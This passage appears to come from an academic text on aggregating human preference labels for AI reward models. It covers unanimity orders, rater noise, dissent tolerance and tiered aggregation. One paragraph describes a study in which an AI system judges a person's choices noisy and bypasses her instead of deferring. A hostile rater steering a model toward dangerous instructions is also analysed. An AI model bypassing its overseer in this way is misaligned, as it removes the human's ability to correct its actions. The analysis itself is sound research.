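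Suppose every rater gives some event a probability of one half, and the group values two outcomes unequally. One option gives the first outcome if the event happens and the second if it doesn't, and another option does the reverse. Every rater is indifferent between the options, so the group must be indifferent too, which requires it to give the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues extend this argument to all probabilities by assuming that events can be divided into smaller ones without limit.

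If the group gives Mia and Ned equal weight, it assigns each place an even chance of getting the trade and values the recommendation at −2. It then chooses the neutral response, even though both raters chose the recommendation. The weights on beliefs can differ from the weights on values, so a group can trust a traffic engineer more about trade without giving the engineer's interests extra weight. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and ruling out negative ones requires further conditions.

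Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, obtains equal weights by comparing a rule's results across different groups. His axioms include equal treatment of raters, continuity and a condition that prevents any rater from imposing a belief on the group. Another axiom applies when a rater who was indifferent between all options acquires preferences. If the group was indifferent between two options, and the rater's new belief gives those options' outcomes the same probabilities as the group's belief did, the rater's new preference must break the tie. The only rule that satisfies these axioms and two others averages the beliefs, rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and adds the utilities up. If Mia's and Ned's utilities each range from −11 to 9, the recommendation scores 1 whichever way the trade turns out, and the neutral response scores 1.1.

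### Why averaging beliefs can go wrong

Averaging gives the wrong answer when raters have different private evidence. Mongin demonstrates this with an urn that contains many black balls and few white ones. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each person how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew black answers 90%, because the other person probably drew black too. Someone who drew white answers 10%. If both answer 10%, their average is 10%, but the observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

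The two people need not have conflicting values, so their agreement is not spurious in Mongin's sense. If both wanted to win the same prize, they would both bet against an even number and lose, and the unanimity order would favor that bet. Mongin also proves that a group that ranks options by subjective expected utility can't avoid the problem by following only agreements in which raters share their reasons, because it must still adopt any unanimous judgment that one event is more likely than its opposite. In the urn example, once the two people hear each other's answers, each can infer that the other drew white, and both change their minds. Raters who work separately can't correct the error this way because they don't hear each other's answers.

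It also matters whether we average beliefs before or after updating them. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, imagines two experts on a disease. The first gives a 90% probability to no outbreak and 10% to a mild one, and the second is certain of a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak. If we average their updated beliefs, mild and severe are equally likely. If we average their original beliefs and then update, the probability of a mild outbreak is only 1/11, or about 9%. Yang prefers the second answer because the first expert had thought an outbreak unlikely, so the news counts against that expert. When the experts have the same utilities, any rule that gives the same result in either order and meets two standard unanimity conditions must copy one expert's beliefs. Averaging does satisfy a weaker requirement, that the order must not matter when the experts originally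 agreed on the probability of every state the news rules out.

### Group rankings with several beliefs

Instead of averaging beliefs, a group can keep several of them and leave some options unranked. Truman Bewley's model represents a person with one utility function $u$ and a set $P$ of plausible beliefs. One option ranks at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every belief in $P$. Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos, Brian Hill and Jean-Marc Tallon studied groups in which the raters and the group all have preferences of this kind. As Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, restates their 2016 theorem, the Pareto principle holds for raters with independent utilities exactly when

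$$u_0 = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i + \beta \quad\text{and}\quad P_0 \subseteq \bigcap_{i:\,\alpha_i>0} P_i,$$

with nonnegative weights $\alpha_i$ that are not all zero. Every belief in the group's set must therefore be plausible to every rater whose utilities count.

Raters can compromise if they share a plausible belief. Any preference they have in common must hold for each of them under that belief, so it also holds for a weighted sum of their utilities. If Mia finds any probability from 0.4 to 0.95 plausible for the center and Ned any from 0.05 to 0.6, the group can count both raters and use the beliefs from 0.4 to 0.6. If it weighs the two raters equally, it then rejects the recommendation. But if Mia's range starts at 0.6 and Ned's ends at 0.4, they share no belief, and the group must ignore one of them.

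Nakamura finds that the problem persists when plausibility is a matter of degree. In his model, a person finds $f$ at least as good as $g$ if

$$\sum_s p(s)u(f(s)) + c(p) \ge \sum_s p(s)u(g(s)) \quad\text{for every belief } p.$$

The number $c(p)$ is zero for the most plausible beliefs and larger for less plausible ones, so less plausible beliefs are less able to block a preference. The model even allows intransitive preferences. Nakamura proves that if raters' utilities are independent and no belief is among the most plausible for all of them, the Pareto principle still forces the group to ignore at least one rater.

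A small difference is enough to cause this because people in Nakamura's model can agree to small gambles that they would reject at higher stakes. Let $p$ be the probability that trade moves to the center, and suppose that $c(p)$ is $(p-0.51)^2$ for Mia and $(p-0.49)^2$ for Ned. A minor road scheme would give the winner 0.01 and take 0.0101 from the loser. Mia's and Ned's inequalities then both hold at every $p$, so both find the scheme at least as good as doing nothing. But the equally weighted sum is −0.0001 in either state. At least one belief has $c_0(p)=0$, and under that belief the group's inequality fails.

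Even a shared set of beliefs can be insufficient if the group must also satisfy the dual Pareto principle, which forbids it to endorse a comparison that no rater endorses. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) applies this principle to two politicians considering a reform. Under the reform, one politician gains 30 in the first state and loses 70 in the second, and the other does the reverse. The status quo gives both 0. Both find any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible for the first state.

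Each politician expects to gain 10 from the reform under whichever of their own beliefs favors it most, so neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform, and under the principle the group can't either. But the reform's average utility is −20 in either state, so a group that weighs the politicians equally prefers the status quo under every belief. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when raters' utilities are independent, the group can count only one rater's utilities, or only those of raters who all hold the same precise belief, under the principle. The principle is much less restrictive when raters agree about probabilities, as in their theorem on lotteries.

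A weaker version applies only when raters value the relevant outcomes in the same way. Suppose both politicians would gain 30 in the first state and lose 70 in the second, so the reform breaks even when the first state has a probability of 0.7. One politician finds probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 plausible, and the other finds those from 0.2 to 0.3 plausible. Neither finds the reform at least as good as the status quo, but a group that adopted only the belief 0.8 would prefer it. Kurata and Nakamura rule this out by requiring that, for every combination of one belief from each rater, the group's set of beliefs contains some weighted average of them. This version permits the group to count everyone's utilities.

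### What the unanimity order gains and keeps

Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon's theorem does not apply to the unanimity order. A group with Bewley's preferences can be undecided about facts, but it has only one utility function and so always ranks outcomes that are certain. The unanimity order also leaves outcomes unranked when raters' values conflict. We can represent it by a set of pairs, each consisting of one rater's belief and that rater's utilities:

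$$f \succsim g \iff \sum_s p_i(s)u_i(f(s)) \ge \sum_s p_i(s)u_i(g(s)) \text{ for every pair } (p_i,u_i).$$

The unanimity order satisfies the Pareto principle by construction, without a dictator, weights or shared beliefs. It also satisfies the dual principle, because X ranks at least as high as Y only if every rater ranks it that way. It avoids Mongin's impossibility because it is incomplete, so the theorem gives developers who want to respect every shared preference a reason to accept gaps in the ranking.

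The order also includes cases of spurious unanimity, because it contains every shared preference, whatever the reasons behind it. Mia and Ned's order ranks the recommendation above the neutral response, although both would reject the recommendation if they shared any probability strictly between 0.45 and 0.55. A policy that followed the order would therefore recommend the bypass. Here the disagreement about facts produces a ranking instead of a gap in the order that would alert the developer.

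A developer who knows the raters' beliefs and utility functions separately can detect this by combining each belief with each utility function. The table gives the recommendation's expected utility for every combination.

| | Mia's utilities | Ned's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's belief | 7 | −9 |
| Ned's belief | −9 | 7 |

The unanimity order uses only the two combinations that belong to actual raters. A stricter order would rank one response above another only if it ranked higher under all four combinations, so it would leave the recommendation and the neutral response unranked. When raters agree on the outcome probabilities, the rows are identical and the two orders rank the responses the same way.

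The stricter order never conflicts with the ranking from averaged beliefs and summed utilities. With any nonnegative weights, the expected utility computed from averaged beliefs and utilities is a weighted average of the table's entries, so when all the entries give the same ranking, it does too. With equal weights, this expected utility is −1 per rater, or −2 in total. The stricter order violates the ordinary Pareto principle, as any order that rejects spurious unanimity must. It also ranks fewer pairs, since 10 raters can produce 100 combinations of beliefs and utilities that must all agree.

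A large and varied pool of raters also provides some protection against spurious unanimity, without any calculation. A single rater with Mia's belief and Ned's values would choose the neutral response and break the agreement. Spurious unanimity is therefore most likely when few raters compare each pair of responses or when raters' beliefs correlate with their interests.

### What one comparison label records

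A comparison label doesn't reveal which of these combinations produced it. If $p$ is the probability that a rater gives to the good outcome, the rater chooses the recommendation over the neutral response when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{\text{loss}}{\text{gain}}.$$

Mia's odds of 9 to 1 exceed the ratio of her loss to her gain, which is about 1.2, so she chooses the recommendation. A rater who considered both outcomes equally likely and stood to gain 9 or lose 1 would give the same label, and the standard triple doesn't include the odds or the stakes that distinguish the two raters.

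More labels of the same kind may not help separate a rater's beliefs from their values. Savage's theory recovers a person's beliefs and utilities from their preferences, but it requires preferences over bets that attach the same outcomes to different states. It also assumes that the person values each outcome equally in every state. Raters compare whatever responses a language model has produced, and these rarely include such bets.

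The mixture of beliefs and values matters most when a response's value depends on what happens later. Raters must guess the consequences of medical or financial advice, and of code they haven't run. To decide whether a model should answer a question about dangerous chemicals, a rater must guess how likely misuse is and judge how bad it would be. In the car example, Ann may like A partly because she expects a ban to reduce pollution. The problem is smaller for tone, humor and layout, where raters mostly value the response itself, and for answers they can check.

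A developer could separate Mia's beliefs from her values by asking her how likely the trade is to move to the center and, in another question, how good or bad each result would be. Mongin describes a similar procedure for an insurer who consults experts. The insurer estimates each expert's probabilities and utilities, combines the probabilities separately from the utilities, and applies the Pareto principle only to the utilities. Economists call this approach ex post because it respects agreement about outcomes once the uncertainty is gone. The group's belief need not come from the raters, so the developer could replace Mia's and Ned's guesses with a traffic study.

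Mongin gives this approach qualified support. The usual defense of the Pareto principle is that people have authority over their own values, which doesn't extend to facts that others can check against evidence. But a judgment about an outcome usually depends on further factual beliefs. Mongin's example is a hole in the ozone layer, which seems bad only because of what science has established about its effects. Mia's 9 for extra trade likewise depends on what she expects her rent to be. A developer can ask her about that too, but each answer may depend on another prediction, so the developer has to decide when to stop asking and treat the remaining judgments as values.

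## Building the order from rater labels: noise, tolerance and how much survives

The results so far assume that a developer knows each rater's preferences. In practice the developer has only labels, and two raters with the same preference can label a pair differently because one of them misread a response or clicked carelessly. A single mistaken label removes the pair from the unanimity order, just as a real disagreement would. How much of the order survives therefore depends on why raters disagree and how many raters there are.

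### Why raters disagree

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. They counted a pair as contested if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater felt strongly. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. HelpSteer2's developers had left examples with high disagreement out of the public version.

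The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and recorded the causes, sometimes several for one pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
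| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately about causes. Still, most of the disagreement comes from taste or unclear requests, and much less from mistakes. This is a problem for the unanimity order as well as for scalar rewards. Under the unanimity order, a rater who dislikes bullet points can leave a pair unranked just as a rater who thinks a response is dangerous can.

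Scalar reward models barely distinguish pairs on which raters conflict from pairs on which they agree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 on agreed pairs, 1.22 on contested pairs, and 1.34 where raters had strong preferences in both directions. The researchers also tested whether a small gap is a usable sign of conflict, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. The single-score models they tested, including two large public ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49, where guessing would score 0.5. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice made no real difference. A language model asked to compare the responses did no better. It named a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref's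 contested pairs and 73.1% of its agreed ones.

Some labels may reflect no stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had scored the same material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of scores that 1,500 people gave to chatbot responses, one rater gave an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. The researchers found 44 exact repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 57% of these the content gave no basis for a preference, and that in 32% the rater had formed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out. These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, and a 15-point shift need not change which of two responses the rater would choose.

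Ratings also vary with a prompt's wording. In PluriHarms, raters score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. When the same rater scored two prompts with equivalent meanings, the scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. This noise doesn't cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as evidence that unstable judgments bias the result. But a rater who gives every prompt the maximum score is perfectly consistent, so part of the correlation between consistency and higher scores may come from the scale itself. A developer who filters out inconsistent raters may also be filtering out people who find fewer things harmful.

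The amount of disagreement also depends on which responses raters see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide variation in the values they wanted responses to express. Responses from language models varied much less. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, a response reflecting traditional values appeared in only 15% of the sets on average. Asking the model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. Raters who choose among four similar responses may agree only because the set doesn't include a response they would disagree about.

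OpenAI deliberately collected more varied responses. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe how about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses to each value-laden prompt. A model had written the responses from differing viewpoints. Participants also wrote and rated criteria for a good response. In a follow-up study, scores based on those criteria predicted an individual rater's choice a little over 60% of the time, but matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. An average ranking can therefore be fairly predictable even when individual choices are not. OpenAI's earlier report on the project, *Collective alignment* (2025), accepts that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone.

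A forced choice can also make a mild preference look like an objection. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had 20 Malaysian participants mark each response as acceptable or not. For example, a person asked when the country became independent might accept both 1957, when Malaya did, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Each prompt had three responses and three raters. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more raters. However, raters accepted 65% of the responses they saw, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have produced the same outcome on about 80% of prompts. The result therefore shows that raters were lenient, but gives little evidence that they agreed about particular responses. It also shows that a label for B over A often comes from someone who would have accepted A.

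Comparing the rate of Condorcet cycles with the rate that random rankings would produce can partly distinguish noise from conflict. *TASTE* (2026) makes this comparison on a dataset in which five raters rank four AI-generated designs. Noise around a shared order makes cycles rarer, while several factions with unrelated preferences make them more common. But the test can miss two opposed camps. If everyone in each camp has the same ranking, the larger camp wins every pair and no cycle appears, as with Ann and Cal against Ben.

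### How fast unanimity shrinks

Suppose that raters have the same preference on every pair, but each independently gives the label that matches it only 90% of the time. The chance that all $n$ raters give the matching label for a pair is $0.9^n$, which is 59% for 5 raters, 12% for 20, and about 0.003% for 100. With 100 raters, the order is almost empty even though their preferences are identical.

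Real raters disagree more on some pairs than on others. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that five raters comparing the aesthetic quality of images all gave the same answer on 42.4% of pairs, and that at least four did so on 65.6%. If agreement were equally likely on every pair, a unanimity rate of 42.4% would imply that at least four raters agreed on about 82% of pairs. The reported 65.6% is well below that, which suggests that some pairs are easy and others nearly evenly split.

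As raters are added, the share of pairs on which they all agree shrinks more slowly if agreement varies across pairs. If raters match the common view 99% of the time on half of the pairs and 81% of the time on the other half, the average is still 90%, but 100 raters all agree on 18% of pairs. Hard pairs drop out of the order much faster than easy ones, which is roughly what a developer would want.

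The rate also varies with the task and the form of the question. *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports 78.4% unanimity in ConvAbuse, a dataset about abusive language in chatbot conversations, although each item has only 3.3 labels on average. In the image study, raters also scored images from 1 to 5. Comparisons derived from those scores were unanimous on only 28.7% of pairs, compared with 42.4% for direct comparisons.

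A developer can keep more pairs by using fewer raters, but their unanimity is then weaker evidence that the wider population agrees. If a fifth of that population disagreed with a comparison, five randomly chosen raters would still all support it 33% of the time, and twenty would do so about 1% of the time. With one rater per pair, every strict preference is unanimous. Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that two datasets, PRISM and Anthropic's HH, have one rater per prompt. Their own dataset, Community Alignment, has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each. Even there, each rater picks one response out of four, so no label compares the other three with each other.

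### One rater's veto

Even raters who pay no attention have a veto under the unanimity order. If a fourth rater labels the car example at random, each of the three agreed pairs has an even chance of staying in the order. With three such raters in a pool of a thousand, about an eighth of the pairs on which everyone else agrees would remain. By contrast, one rater in a thousand can change a pooled win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

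A hostile rater who wants a model to keep giving dangerous instructions can do more targeted damage by labeling them as better than every safe answer. The order then ranks nothing above those instructions, whatever the other 999 raters think. One rater's veto cannot rank them above a safe answer, but because they are undominated, a policy that follows only the unanimity order can still choose them.

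The most direct remedy for carelessness is to ask each rater the same question several times. If a rater's slips are independent, taking the majority of three answers cuts a 10% error rate to 2.8%, and taking the majority of five cuts it to about 0.9%. A hundred raters would then all agree on 6% of pairs with three answers each and 42% with five, compared with 0.003% with single answers. Repetition removes slips but keeps settled objections. It requires three to five times as many labels, and it does nothing about a hostile rater, who will give the same answer every time.

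Developers can also ask raters for objections separately from rankings. CoVal's raters could both rank responses and mark them as unacceptable. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which uses the dataset to study collective consent, kept 319 prompts on which at least one rater had marked a response as unacceptable. If raters could block a comparison only by using this mark, a dislike of bullet points would no longer block one. A hostile or careless rater could still misuse the mark.

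### Tolerating some dissent

Another remedy is to keep a comparison even if a few raters reject it, up to a maximum share $\tau$, called the dissent tolerance. The table shows how many pairs survive when each rater matches the common view 90% of the time.

| Raters | No dissent | Up to 10% dissent | Up to 20% dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 59% | 92% |
| 20 | 12% | 68% | 96% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 58% | 99.9% |

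Adding raters makes the order more complete when the tolerance is well above the error rate, but destroys it when the tolerance is zero. A tolerance of 5% also prevents five hostile raters in a hundred from vetoing a comparison by themselves, but they use up the whole tolerance, so a single honest dissenter can then block the comparison.

However, a tolerance cannot separate slips from minority views. A 10% tolerance discards the dissent of a tenth of raters whether they clicked the wrong button or object on principle.

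Counting dissent separately for each pair can also break transitivity. Suppose ten raters compare X, Y and Z. Eight rank them in that order, one ranks Y over Z over X, and one ranks Z over X over Y. Only one rater rejects X over Y, and only one rejects Y over Z, but both dissenters reject X over Z. A tolerance of 10% would therefore rank X over Y and Y over Z but leave X and Z unranked.

Longer chains of comparisons can form a loop. Suppose ten raters rank ten responses. The first ranks them in order from 1 to 10, the second starts from 2 and puts 1 last, the third starts from 3 and puts 1 and then 2 last, and so on. Nine of the ten raters prefer response 1 to 2, nine prefer 2 to 3, and so on, up to the nine who prefer 10 to 1. If a rule accepts any comparison with 90% support, chaining these comparisons ranks every response above itself. A loop of $\ell$ responses requires a tolerance of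 at least $1/\ell$, because every rater with a consistent ranking must reject at least one of its steps. Strict unanimity among such raters therefore never produces a loop, but any fixed positive tolerance can once there are enough responses.

### Selective aggregation

Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025), in *Selective Preference Aggregation*, prevent loops by sorting responses into tiers. Every response in a higher tier ranks above every response in a lower one, and the method makes no claim about two responses in the same tier. They are incomparable, not equally good. Given $p$ raters and a tolerance below one half, the method looks for the tiers that

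$$\text{maximize the number of pairs in different tiers}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \#\{k : \text{not } i \succ_k j\} \le \tau p \quad\text{whenever } i \text{ is in a higher tier than } j.$$

The left-hand side counts the raters who do not strictly prefer $i$ to $j$, so a tie counts as dissent.

The algorithm turns this into a problem about arrows between responses:

1. For each ordered pair, count the raters who find $i$ at least as good as $j$. If there are more than $\tau p$ of them, draw an arrow from $i$ to $j$. The arrow means that $j$ must not go in a higher tier than $i$, because too many raters would object.
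2. Put two responses in the same tier if a path of arrows leads from each to the other. Neither can be above the other, so they have to be together.
3. Arrange the tiers so that all arrows between them point downward.

Each of the $p$ raters finds $i$ at least as good as $j$ or the reverse, so at least one of the two counts is $p/2$ or more. Because the tolerance is below one half, every pair of responses has an arrow in at least one direction. This fixes the order of the tiers and makes the best solution unique. The running time is proportional to $n^2p$ for $n$ responses, which is about the time it takes to read all the labels.

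In the example with X, Y and Z, the two dissenters add an arrow from Z to X. This completes a loop with the arrows from X to Y and from Y to Z, so all three responses share a tier. The ten rotated rankings likewise put all ten responses in one tier. The method avoids contradictory rankings by dropping every comparison that is part of a loop.

With Ann, Ben and Cal, the tolerance has only two distinct settings. At zero, one supporter is enough for an arrow. Ann and Cal supply arrows from A to B, C and D, and Ben supplies arrows from all three back to A. The arrows therefore lead from every response to every other through A, so all four fall into one tier. The unanimity order ranks B over C and C over D, but the single tier loses both comparisons. For example, the arrow from C to A means C can't be below A, and the arrow from A to B means A can't be below B, so C can't be below B.

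At a tolerance of 1/3, an arrow needs two supporters. Ben's arrows disappear, and the method returns the majority's full ranking: A, B, C, D. Between the two settings, the number of ranked pairs jumps directly from zero to six.

A developer can recover some of the comparisons that the tiers lose by applying the unanimity order inside each tier. The combined ranking is still transitive because the order between tiers always takes priority. The added comparisons overrule no rater. At zero tolerance, this restores B over C over D and leaves A unranked, so tiers are useful only when the tolerance is positive.

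The tolerance caps the share of raters who can be overruled on each comparison, but not how often any one rater is overruled. At 1/3, the ranking overrules Ben on all three comparisons with A and never overrules anyone else. Kadekodi and colleagues acknowledge that the same rater may lose every time. Counting dissent one pair at a time can't reveal such patterns. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) points out that two populations can split identically on every pair and still disagree in different ways. If half of a population ranks three responses as 1, 2, 3 and the other half as 3, 2, 1, every pair splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But the first population has two opposed camps and a compromise that is everyone's second choice.

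### Missing labels and new responses

A developer can record each missing label as a tie, which counts as dissent from both possible rankings. Kadekodi and colleagues prove that any comparison that survives this treatment will still hold once the real labels are collected. Suppose Ann has not yet compared A with B. At a tolerance of 1/3, the method puts A and B in the top tier, followed by C and then D. Whatever Ann decides, A and B will both stay above C, and C above D.

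They also state that a ranking built at tolerance $\tau$ would hold if a share $\tau$ of the labels changed. The car example contradicts this. The three raters supply 18 labels, and if Ann corrects just one, on A against B, then B moves above A at a tolerance of 1/3. When a comparison already goes against as many raters as the rules allow, one more changed label can overturn it.

Adding a response can merge tiers but not split them. For example, if B, C and D are the only candidates, the method puts them in three separate tiers at zero tolerance, but adding A merges all three. The method therefore violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem, as Borda's rule does, but here a new response can only remove existing comparisons, not reverse them.

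If a majority of raters prefers one response to all others, that response will be alone in the top tier at every tolerance above some threshold below one half. This threshold measures how much dissent the developer must overrule to name a winner. The ranking changes only at a limited number of tolerance values, so a second algorithm computes every possible ranking in one run. The developer can look at all of them before choosing.

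### How much survives in real rankings

Kadekodi and colleagues applied the method to five datasets, none of which involves language models. The table gives the share of pairs the method ranks at three tolerances: zero, the smallest positive value that produces at least two tiers, and the largest value below one half.

| Dataset | Options | Raters | Zero | Smallest positive | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
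| Votes for basketball coach of the year | 7 | 100 | 0% | 57.1% | 71.4% |
| Seasons of the television show *Survivor* | 39 | 6 | 5.1% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Law schools | 20 | 5 | 59.5% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Computer science departments | 175 | 5 | 0% | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Types of sushi | 10 | 5,000 | 0% | 35.6% | 100% |

The "raters" of law schools are five published rankings that use similar measures, which may explain their agreement. For computer science departments, the raters are five research fields, and a department that is strong in one can be weak in another. With 175 options, a chain of disagreements also has many ways to close into a loop, so a few conflicts can merge many options into one very large tier. For sushi, the complete ranking appears only when the tolerance is close to one half, so it overrules nearly half of the respondents on some pairs.

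The researchers then dropped or reversed 10% of the labels at random and repeated this 100 times. The selective rankings never reversed a comparison, but established methods did. Borda's rule reversed up to 19% of comparisons among the basketball coaches, and Kemeny's method, which chooses the ranking with the least total disagreement, reversed up to 45.8% among the law schools.

This stability came partly from leaving pairs unranked. At the largest tolerance, dropping 10% of the labels typically removed every comparison in four of the five datasets, including all 45 pairs of sushi. A dropped label counts as dissent, and comparisons near a tolerance of one half have few supporters beyond the number they need. Kadekodi and colleagues think the collapse correctly reflects that missing labels could overturn the ranking, but they accept that it makes the method impractical when each rater labels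 only a few pairs, as is usual in preference datasets for language models. If five raters could have compared a pair and only one did, the missing labels alone count as 80% dissent. They suggest adding assumptions about how likely the missing raters are to agree, or choosing more carefully which labels to collect.

### A test on toxic conversations

Their test closest to reward modeling is a classifier for toxic chatbot conversations. The DICES dataset contains 350 conversations that 123 raters marked as toxic, benign or unsure. The researchers picked five raters at random to supply training labels and held back the other 118 for testing. They combined the five raters' judgments by majority vote, by a version of Borda's rule and by selective aggregation, and took a fourth set of labels from an in-house expert. They then trained a small language model on each set.

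Each rater has a separate error rate, computed against that rater's own labels. It is the average of the false alarm rate and the rate of missed toxic conversations, so guessing gives 50%. The training labels from selective aggregation had an average error of 28.2% for the five raters, compared with 37.8% for majority vote. The model trained on the selective aggregation labels had an error of 29.9% for those five and 39.9% for the 118 held-out raters, compared with 38.4% and 44.5% for the model trained on Borda labels. About 60% of the held-out raters had an error of 40% or less with selective aggregation, but only about 20% did with either majority vote or Borda's rule.

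An error of 39.9% is still closer to guessing than to agreement, and the experiment used only one small group of training raters. It also doesn't test the tolerance in its usual sense. Raters marked each conversation separately, so two conversations are tied for a rater who gave them the same mark, and counting these ties as dissent would leave almost nothing ranked. Kadekodi and colleagues therefore counted only the raters who had marked the two conversations differently, so a single rater could decide a pair. They then used the largest tolerance that kept the graph of arrows connected. Part of the improvement over majority vote may come from using tiers, which preserve degrees of toxicity that a majority label of toxic or benign would lose.

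## Fitting several utilities from comparisons

Counting agreement pair by pair ranks only responses that raters have compared, but a reward model also has to handle responses nobody has seen. It can do this and still leave some pairs unranked if it gives each response $y$ several numbers, $u_1(y), \dots, u_d(y)$ (omitting the prompt), instead of one. As in any multi-utility representation, one response then ranks at least as high as another exactly when it scores at least as high on every component. The order therefore can't contain the loops that arise from counting dissent separately on each pair. The network needs only a last layer with $d$ outputs instead of one, but finding labels that determine those outputs is harder.

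### Raters or standards

If the dataset records who gave each label, the developer can train each component on one rater's comparisons with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The gaps in the partial order appear when the developer combines the components, so no rater has to report one. But errors accumulate as components are added. If each of ten components ranks a unanimous pair correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten rank it correctly only about 60% of the time.

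A component can also stand for a standard that one rater applies. Suppose Eva judges answers to the question about banning cars by their force and fairness. Her utilities match Ann's for force and Ben's for fairness. Response B, the clear account of both sides, then beats response A, the polemic, by 6 on fairness and loses to it by 4 on force. The developer can observe only Eva's overall answer, not the two standards.

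The mathematics is the same in both cases. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* notes that objectives can play the role of raters, with dominance on every objective replacing unanimity. But resolving a disagreement between Ann and Ben means overruling one of them, while Eva can resolve a conflict between her own objectives without overruling anyone.

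Some developers avoid hidden standards by asking for a separate label for each standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. They must know in advance which standards matter to raters.

### What forced choices hide

Benavoli and colleagues argue that a rational person forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the learner. They suppose she settles the conflict between her standards by weighting them, and that the weights vary slightly between occasions.

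Let Eva's weight on force be $w$, with an average of one half and a standard deviation of 0.1. B's weighted lead over A is $6(1-w) - 4w = 6 - 10w$, so she picks B whenever $w$ is below 0.6, which is about 84% of the time. If the developer asks her twice, her answers conflict about 27% of the time. In general, if $x$ leads $y$ by $\delta_1$ on one standard and $\delta_2$ on the other, and the weight on the first standard has average $t$ and a small standard deviation $s$, then

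$$P(x \text{ over } y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\delta_1 + (1-t)\delta_2}{s\,|\delta_1 - \delta_2|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the average weighted lead. The denominator acts as noise, and it is large when the standards conflict.

B's average weighted lead over A is 1. A response that beats another by 1 on both standards has the same average lead, but Eva always picks it. A scalar reward that uses her average weighting gives both pairs the same gap, so a Bradley-Terry model predicts the same choice rate for both. The learner would treat some of Eva's choices as random errors, although she knows exactly what she values.

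Benavoli and colleagues study human oversight with a game in which an AI system can carry out a proposal, do nothing or defer to a person. If the person always picks what she prefers, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. But if her choices look noisy and the system has no uncertainty about her utilities, deferring is never optimal, because she would sometimes reject the better option. A system trained on Eva's forced labels could therefore bypass her because of errors she didn't make. If the person can say that options are incomparable and is otherwise rational, no other action dominates deferring.

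This conclusion is weaker for a system that is uncertain about Eva's utilities, since such a system may defer even to someone whose choices look noisy. The argument also assumes that the weight varies. If Eva always weighted her standards equally, she would always choose B, and no one could tell from her consistent labels that she had found the pair hard to rank.

Some behavioral evidence supports letting raters defer a choice. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* cites experiments by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues in which people who could defer were more consistent than people who had to choose.

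### Learning from sets of acceptable options

The models of Benavoli and colleagues learn from a set of options and the subset that a person keeps. For example, Eva keeps only B when offered B and C, but keeps both options when offered A and B. The models assume one of two rules: people keep every option that no other option beats on all utilities, or they keep every option that is best on at least one utility.

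The rules agree on pairs but can differ on larger sets. In the earlier example with responses J, K and L, the two raters' utilities can instead represent one person's two standards. The dominance rule then keeps all three responses, but the other rule drops L because it is best on neither standard.

The method starts from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives similar options similar utilities, and updates it on the recorded choices. A candidate set of utilities is ruled out if one kept option beats another on every utility, or if a discarded option beats all the kept ones on any utility. Replacing these strict conditions with probabilities allows for mistakes.

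In a simulated example, each option is a number between 1 and 9, and a person has two hidden utilities. The method recovered both utilities from 100 choices among 60 options, but only up to an increasing transformation, such as squaring positive values. This is enough to rank single responses but not policies.

A person with only one utility may also keep both options because the difference is too small to notice. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish this from a conflict between utilities, but the recorded choice is the same in both cases. An unclear prompt could produce that choice too, and unclear prompts were a common cause of disagreement in the preference datasets described earlier.

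### A Bradley-Terry model with four labels

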